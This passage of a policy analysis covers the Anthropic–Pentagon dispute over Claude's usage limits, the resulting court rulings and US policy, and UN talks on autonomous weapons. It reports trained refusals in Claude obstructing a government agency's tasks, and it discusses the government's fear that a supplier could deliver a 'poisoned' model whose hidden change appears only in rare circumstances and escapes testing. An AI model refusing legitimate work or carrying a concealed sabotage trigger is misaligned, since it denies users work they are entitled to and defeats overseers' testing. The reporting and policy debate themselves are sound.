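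Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Michael's memo had justified the designation by calling Anthropic a hostile party, but on 4 March he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Was Claude too unreliable?

Amodei told Michael that Anthropic set the limits because of how its models behave and fail, not to second-guess how the Pentagon runs operations. The general point is sound, because language models can make mistaken judgments, and the risk grows when they act with little supervision. Michael's memo focused on whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic rather than on whether Claude could do this work.

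But Lin's account of the emails gives no error rates, so an outsider can't judge how far Claude fell short or what result would have satisfied Anthropic. The company also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so a more reliable model might not have ended the dispute.

Even if the refusal keeps Claude out of autonomous weapons, the Pentagon could still build them. Drones mostly find targets with image-recognition software, which other companies sell. Hegseth also told Amodei that he had many other AI vendors who had never raised such concerns.

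### Would the limits have been a veto?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington appeal. Its lawyer, Joel Thayer, argues that a company may refuse to work with the government, but can't expect to become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

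There is a good argument against letting AI companies limit how armed forces use their models. Voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive, and a force with five AI suppliers could end up with five different sets of company rules. On the other hand, manufacturers routinely tell customers what a product can't safely do. A limit based on test results is closer to an aircraft's maximum load than to a veto, although this doesn't apply to limits based on the company's values.

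The documents partly support the accusation. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions. In such a case, the company would have decided whether an operation could use Claude. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

The two courts describe a second incident differently. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refers in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation then under way. According to Lin, an Anthropic executive had only questioned the use in a comment to a software vendor, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it. Before the blacklisting, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had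 no objection. Freedberg writes that Anthropic had questioned Claude's reported use in planning operations against Venezuela and Iran.

On this evidence, Anthropic asked about an operation but didn't block one. A commander might still reasonably worry about a supplier that asks such questions during a war.

### What a supplier can enforce on a military network

Anthropic gave the California court evidence about its technical control, which the government didn't rebut. Once Claude is running on a Pentagon system, the company can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Its possible ways to enforce a limit therefore look weak:

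| Method | How it works | Weakness on a military network |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The customer promises not to use the model in certain ways | The supplier can't see a breach, so someone would have to tell it |
| Training | The model learns to refuse some requests | The customer can find refusals in testing and reject that version |
| Monitoring | Software detects harmful requests and may block them | In Claude Gov it only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see |
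| Withholding new models | The supplier stops delivering updates | The version already installed keeps working |

Training is the only one of these limits that could stop a task on the network without the customer's cooperation. The D.C. Circuit gave this more weight than Lin did, noting that restrictions built into Claude had stopped government users' tasks more than once. Lin examined one such case from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The case is weak evidence about Claude Gov, but it shows that a trained limit can obstruct a customer even when the company doesn't intend it to.

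The Pentagon's account of the danger changed during the case. In mid-March Michael said that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued that the company might deliver a "poisoned" new version. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before using it, which makes delivering one undetected harder, but tests of ordinary tasks could miss a change designed to appear only in rare circumstances. They could miss such a change from any supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

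### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two different laws. Lin suspended the measures on 26 March in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI "during an active military conflict". It upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

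The rulings differ partly because the laws differ. The law Lin considered concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She held that it covers covert attacks, not open disagreement over a contract. The law in the Washington case refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered necessary.

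In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words point to different threats.

The courts also disagreed about motive. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. Katsas replied that the Pentagon had tolerated the company's advocacy for years and acted only when Anthropic rejected the contract term (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, didn't address motive because she thought the law didn't authorise the designation. The timing alone can't show which account is right, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a public criticism and a refusal to sign.

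Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier, so the legal dispute is over what else the government may do to a company that says no. Neither ruling depended on whether Claude is safe enough for autonomous weapons, and neither requires the Pentagon to buy it.

For now, the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

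### NSPM-11's terms for suppliers

Trump's June 2026 memorandum, which also ordered the update to Directive 3000.09, made the Pentagon's position policy for all national security agencies. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy, either for "convenience" or, if they hold the supplier at fault, for "default". Freedberg describes the target as any company that tries to restrict government use of its AI. The word "repeatedly" seems to leave room for a single disagreement, but it would be risky for a supplier to rely on that.

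Agencies can get limited waivers for pressing needs. One apparently covers Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model in use at the National Security Agency. That waiver weakens the claim that the company is too dangerous to deal with, and it shows that the government will use a supplier it distrusts if the product is good enough.

The memorandum also forbids arrangements in which a supplier could disable or alter an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This is a sensible rule for any army, because a company's staff, or a hacker in its network, could otherwise switch off software during a battle. Claude Gov already complied, judging by the evidence in the California case. The rule would matter more for models that suppliers run on their own servers. It is less clear how it applies to refusals that a company trains into a model before delivery, though the Pentagon would have little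 reason to object to one it had found in testing and accepted.

Jack Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, told Freedberg that the memorandum "comes from the Anthropic dispute". He thought it came too late to affect the lawsuits but might give the administration a "do-over" if it lost. Companies now have most of their bargaining power over limits before they sign a contract.

### What other suppliers agree to

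Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to provide AI to the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the terms only through a leaked memo in which Amodei told his staff that the deal's "safety layer" was "safety theater". Amodei runs a rival company that had just lost the business, so his view is poor evidence of how well the layer works. How much the layer limits the Pentagon would depend on whether the Pentagon could switch it off and whether OpenAI would find out. A layer that could block a lawful operation would conflict with what Hegseth had demanded from Anthropic, but one that only warned users about unreliable results would not.

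Under the January strategy, "any lawful use" is the standard term for Google and every other company that sells AI services to the Pentagon. The term doesn't ban autonomous weapons. If senior officials approved the search drone under Directive 3000.09, a supplier that had accepted it would have no contractual grounds to object to its model choosing the drone's targets. If Hegseth loosened the directive, the contract would allow more uses without anyone renegotiating it.

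Some OpenAI and Google employees disagree with the Pentagon and supported Anthropic in the Washington case in a personal capacity.

The Pentagon is right that limits on military use of AI are better set by law than by contract, because a law applies no matter which company supplies the model. But this works only if the law contains those limits, and no US statute yet requires a person to approve each attack.

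### French and British suppliers

Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon could not take the same form in Europe. The two supply-chain laws Hegseth invoked are American, but a French or British ministry could still disagree with a supplier over what its model may be used for.

Britain's partnership with Palantir exposes it to US government decisions as well as Palantir's own terms. Hegseth's February ban covered any "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the US military. Read literally, it would have stopped a British arms company that sold to the Pentagon from using Claude even on British projects. The US government later conceded that this part of the order had no legal basis. An American contractor might still remove a banned model from the products it sells abroad to avoid maintaining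 two versions.

If American suppliers dropped their limits under pressure from the US government, British forces would lose a safeguard that their own government hadn't written. The UK's defence AI policy, JSP 936, would still require human involvement, which is a good reason not to rely on a supplier's terms.

France's work with Mistral and other domestic companies makes it less exposed to US government decisions, but a domestic supplier can also refuse some military uses, as Anthropic did. Hegseth could turn to several other large American AI companies, while France has fewer domestic alternatives. France's defence AI agency can train models itself, which may help more than working with domestic companies.

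A dispute between a company and the French government would more likely concern SALIA, which the government permits, than SALA, which it already rejects. For example, a company might refuse to let its model choose targets within limits set by a commander.

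## What have France, the UK and the US accepted internationally?

None of the three countries has accepted a treaty specifically on autonomous weapons. The same international law governs their attacks whether they use a drone, a bomb or a rifle. In September 2026, all three agreed to a list of non-binding points about autonomous weapons. In November, they agreed to spend two more years drafting an "instrument" that may or may not become binding.

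### How the CCW works

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. The convention sets general terms, and five protocols deal with particular subjects, such as blinding lasers. Each country chooses which protocols to join, so a new protocol on these weapons would not bind the US unless the US accepted it.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop an agreement. In practice, each government can veto any phrase, and can prevent others from adopting a protocol that it never meant to join itself.

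Britain considers the consensus rule a strength. The United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, submitted in 2024, calls the rule "crucial" because new rules would have to cover every country likely to develop these weapons, so those countries should negotiate them. But countries rarely reach consensus. The CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons for 30 years, according to Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). A 2003 protocol covers only the clearing of unexploded shells and other remnants after the fighting.

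CCW parties first put autonomous weapons on their agenda in 2013 and held three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016, according to dig.watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal expert group followed, and in 2023 the parties asked it to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording, which the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* calls carefully crafted, let supporters of a treaty and supporters of a voluntary code work on the same text. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

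### What the experts' text would prohibit and limit

The group's draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has two levels. The first prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that:

- cause unnecessary suffering by their nature, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot otherwise comply with the law of armed conflict;
- have effects that their users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires;
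- attack civilians or civilian objects.

Most of this repeats existing law, so a government that already accepts that law would give up little. The second prohibition is the most useful, because it gives a reviewer a specific reason to reject a weapon. For example, it rules out using the search drone above a busy road if nobody can predict what the drone will do there.

The second level regulates the remaining autonomous weapons. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways states "should" ensure it. They should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and restrict the weapon to military objects. They should also prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention.

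The search drone could meet most of these conditions because it has limits on area, time and type of target. The draft lets states choose between timely deactivation and a mechanism that destroys or disables the weapon, so the drone could use a timer instead of the radio link, which jamming can cut. A person would have to assess the legal obligations, but the draft doesn't require anyone to approve each attack.

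On 1 September 2026 Bonnie Docherty told the expert group that the draft's structure was a "valuable framework" (Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026)). The version adopted three days later was weaker. According to Washington Post reporting in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day. They removed a requirement that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", and another that users take ethics into account.

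They also removed a provision for people to review AI-identified targets before an attack. That provision would have been the most important safeguard for the search drone, because it would have prevented the drone from firing after losing its link. The newspaper relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, which took place without UN cameras or civil society observers. Austria publicly complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had gone, which supports the newspaper's general account.

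### A definition that Britain had resisted

The group also agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. On the last day, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out how delegations should understand the definition, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The definition depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, regardless of what its designers intended. A Patriot battery that can fire by itself would therefore seem to count, even if its crew always keeps it in manual mode.

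The chair also distinguishes a "specific group of targets" from a class of targets, much as the Pentagon's directive does. On this reading, a weapon programmed only to look for tanks counts as choosing its own targets.

Britain joined the consensus, although in 2024 it had refused the House of Lords' request for a definition and objected to basing one on capability. The chair called the agreed text a "working characterization", so Britain does not have to adopt it domestically, but members of Parliament can now hold ministers to it.

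The UN definition of autonomous weapons also includes some that French policy permits, such as a SALIA that selects its own targets within limits set by its commander. The ban France calls for on fully autonomous weapons would therefore cover far fewer weapons than the experts' definition.

### "Control and human judgment"

During the last session, the phrase "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgment". In the new order, "human" no longer clearly describes "control", so the phrase could also cover control by software. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

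The phrase leaves open how closely they must exercise this control. Italy described the control as direct or indirect, which would allow a commander to exercise it by setting limits before launch. Turkey said for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant human control. Even Russia, which opposes any new restriction, calls human control important, but wants each state to decide what form it takes. A phrase that all these governments can accept commits France, the UK and the US to little beyond their present rules.

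France had a particular reason to be dissatisfied. Its statement in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting a week later, lists points that the report left out or that needed more work. One was a limit on weapons changing their own mission parameters. This ability makes a weapon a SALA, which is what France most wants to ban, and the group had not fully settled how to limit it.

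### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference, which began in Geneva on 16 November 2026, had to decide what to do with the experts' text. By August more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on it, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Halfway through the conference, the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

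The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty and wanted to finish within a year. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and by Thursday evening every operative part of the main proposal was in dispute. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording then changed:

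| Time | Proposed wording | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law | A clear promise of new rules |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements | The commitment to a protocol |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any mention of binding force |
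| By 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The word "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions |

The conference adopted the last version of the mandate on 21 November. The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. According to the legal news site Jurist, states will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the group has drafted it. The mandate also leaves open whether the instrument will ban anything.

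The loss of "negotiate" may matter less than the headlines suggested, since governments that draft a text by consensus are in effect negotiating. The loss of "protocol" and "prohibitions" is more serious, because supporters must now win agreement on both again, and any one country can block it.

*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, as calling the mandate "a significant step forward". The mandate is a step forward because the group's previous task was to list elements and its new one is to write an instrument. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The conference also failed to meet the UN secretary-general's goal of starting treaty negotiations in 2026.

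### Who blocked a treaty?

Russia objected most openly. Its delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind, and Russia refused the 2 a.m. text. Løvold, writing for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, also blames the United States. He argues that both countries got what they wanted.

Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian distinguished more sharply between Russia and the US, saying that Russia was filibustering while American delegates were looking for a statement that everyone could accept. This account is compatible with the previous one. The US opposed a commitment to binding rules, and the majority dropped that commitment during the night, partly to satisfy the US. Russia then refused to accept the remaining text.

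In September, American diplomats had praised the experts' definition and the paragraphs on control, and asked for several more years of work, with more sessions and separate subgroups on legal and technical questions. They also wanted governments to voluntarily share information about how they apply the law. Docherty dismissed a US proposal to take five years to settle a mandate, telling the Guardian that states can negotiate a whole treaty within 15 months.

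There is a reasonable argument for some of the American plan. For example, the experts had not settled when a modified weapon needs a new legal review, and a treaty that ignored retrained software would soon be out of date. But subgroups could also work on such questions during treaty negotiations, so the subject's complexity does not justify leaving the legal form open.

### France and Britain in the middle

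France wants an agreement that bans fully autonomous weapons and regulates weapons with some autonomous functions. In September it said the new mandate could be for negotiations, but that it would help find wording acceptable to everyone. On 22 October it joined Ireland, Germany, Italy and others in a 50-state call for a strict negotiating mandate. They proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by that year's annual meeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

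This is hard to reconcile with the Guardian's account of the conference. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that account, France and Germany were among the countries that resisted a new law and preferred a non-binding agreement. France may have lowered its demands during the week, as it had hinted it might. The October call is firmer evidence of what France wanted at the start.

Britain did not join the call. In its 2024 submission, it says there is "no gap" in how existing law applies to autonomy in weapons, and proposes an authoritative statement of that law together with good practice. It also wants every country to ensure context-appropriate human involvement, but would keep that rule non-binding and let each government judge what is appropriate.

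In September 2026 British diplomats welcomed the experts' report and asked for a new mandate that could "command broad support". They neither asked for treaty negotiations nor ruled them out. Their tone was softer than in 2024, but the UK's position had not clearly changed.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly also debates autonomous weapons. It decides by majority, so no country has a veto, but its resolutions on the subject are not binding. France, the UK and the US all voted for the 2024 resolution, which set up informal consultations in New York. In 2025, France and the UK voted for the next resolution, while the US and Russia voted against it.

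The 2025 United Nations draft called on the CCW's parties to complete the experts' elements "with a view to future negotiations", so a government could support it without promising to sign a treaty. In 2026, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that they were ready to launch negotiations, the Guardian reported. Bot Mutiny gives the total but not how France, the UK or the US voted.

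The 163 votes may exceed the 98 states that the campaign counted in Geneva partly because the Assembly has far more members than the CCW, and partly because voting for a resolution commits a government to less than backing a particular mandate does.

### Voluntary agreements

In February 2023 the United States launched its own alternative to a treaty, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It published a revised text that November. France and the UK have endorsed the declaration.

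The declaration covers military AI in general, including decision-support software, which the CCW talks largely leave out. It asks governments to review whether weapons are legal, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems throughout their lives and train the people who use them. Governments should also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of this resembles Directive 3000.09. The declaration bans no weapon and has no inspectors, so its main value is encouraging countries with no rules to write some.

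The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits began in The Hague in 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a non-binding list of principles. The principles affirm human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and call for clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. France and the UK endorsed them, but the US and China did not.

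The US told the November conference that it preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, but nine months earlier it had declined to join the most recent set of such norms.

Britain made another proposal on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he wanted to use the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Its announced subjects are human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, none of which is specific to weapons. Burnham's principle that people must always keep control of AI could in theory apply to weapons, but the G20 includes the US, Russia and China, and the same disagreement about what counts as control would arise there.

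### Should supporters of a treaty leave the CCW?

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to look outside the CCW. They could start negotiations through the General Assembly or hold their own conference, as governments did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. A majority could then adopt clear prohibitions without Russia's consent, and countries outside the CCW could take part. In November the CCW conference excluded several of these countries from its negotiations, and on the last day the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair in protest.

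Some supporters of a treaty don't want to leave the CCW. South Africa asked for a negotiating mandate in September but warned against moving the talks, because splitting them between forums could deepen divisions. India and South Korea also warned about fragmentation, and Japan stressed that the CCW includes the "major players". A breakaway process would therefore probably begin with fewer than 98 states.

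Panama suggested a possible middle course: using Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. France, Belgium, Germany and Singapore had mentioned this option in a joint paper. It would make negotiations easier to start but would not necessarily remove the veto over the result.

The main objection to a separate treaty is that it would lack the countries whose weapons matter most. Russia and the US would almost certainly stay out, and the UK's insistence on including all likely developers suggests that it would too. Countries that do join may later leave if they feel threatened by one that didn't. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mine ban treaty because they felt threatened by Russia, which had never joined. Members of a treaty banning drones that still work under jamming could face the same pressure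 to leave.

France would have a harder choice than Britain because it wants a treaty but its forces fight beside American ones. The cluster munitions treaty allows its members to take part in operations with countries that keep the weapons. A similar clause might make a treaty on autonomous weapons acceptable to France, as long as the ban did not cover SALIA.

A treaty without the main military powers could still be worth having. It would bind its members, give their manufacturers a clear rule, and make it more embarrassing for other countries to use the banned weapons. The CCW includes the main powers, but that matters much less if they agree only to restate existing law. Its new mandate runs until 2028. If one country then vetoes a binding protocol, the others could take the draft to another forum.
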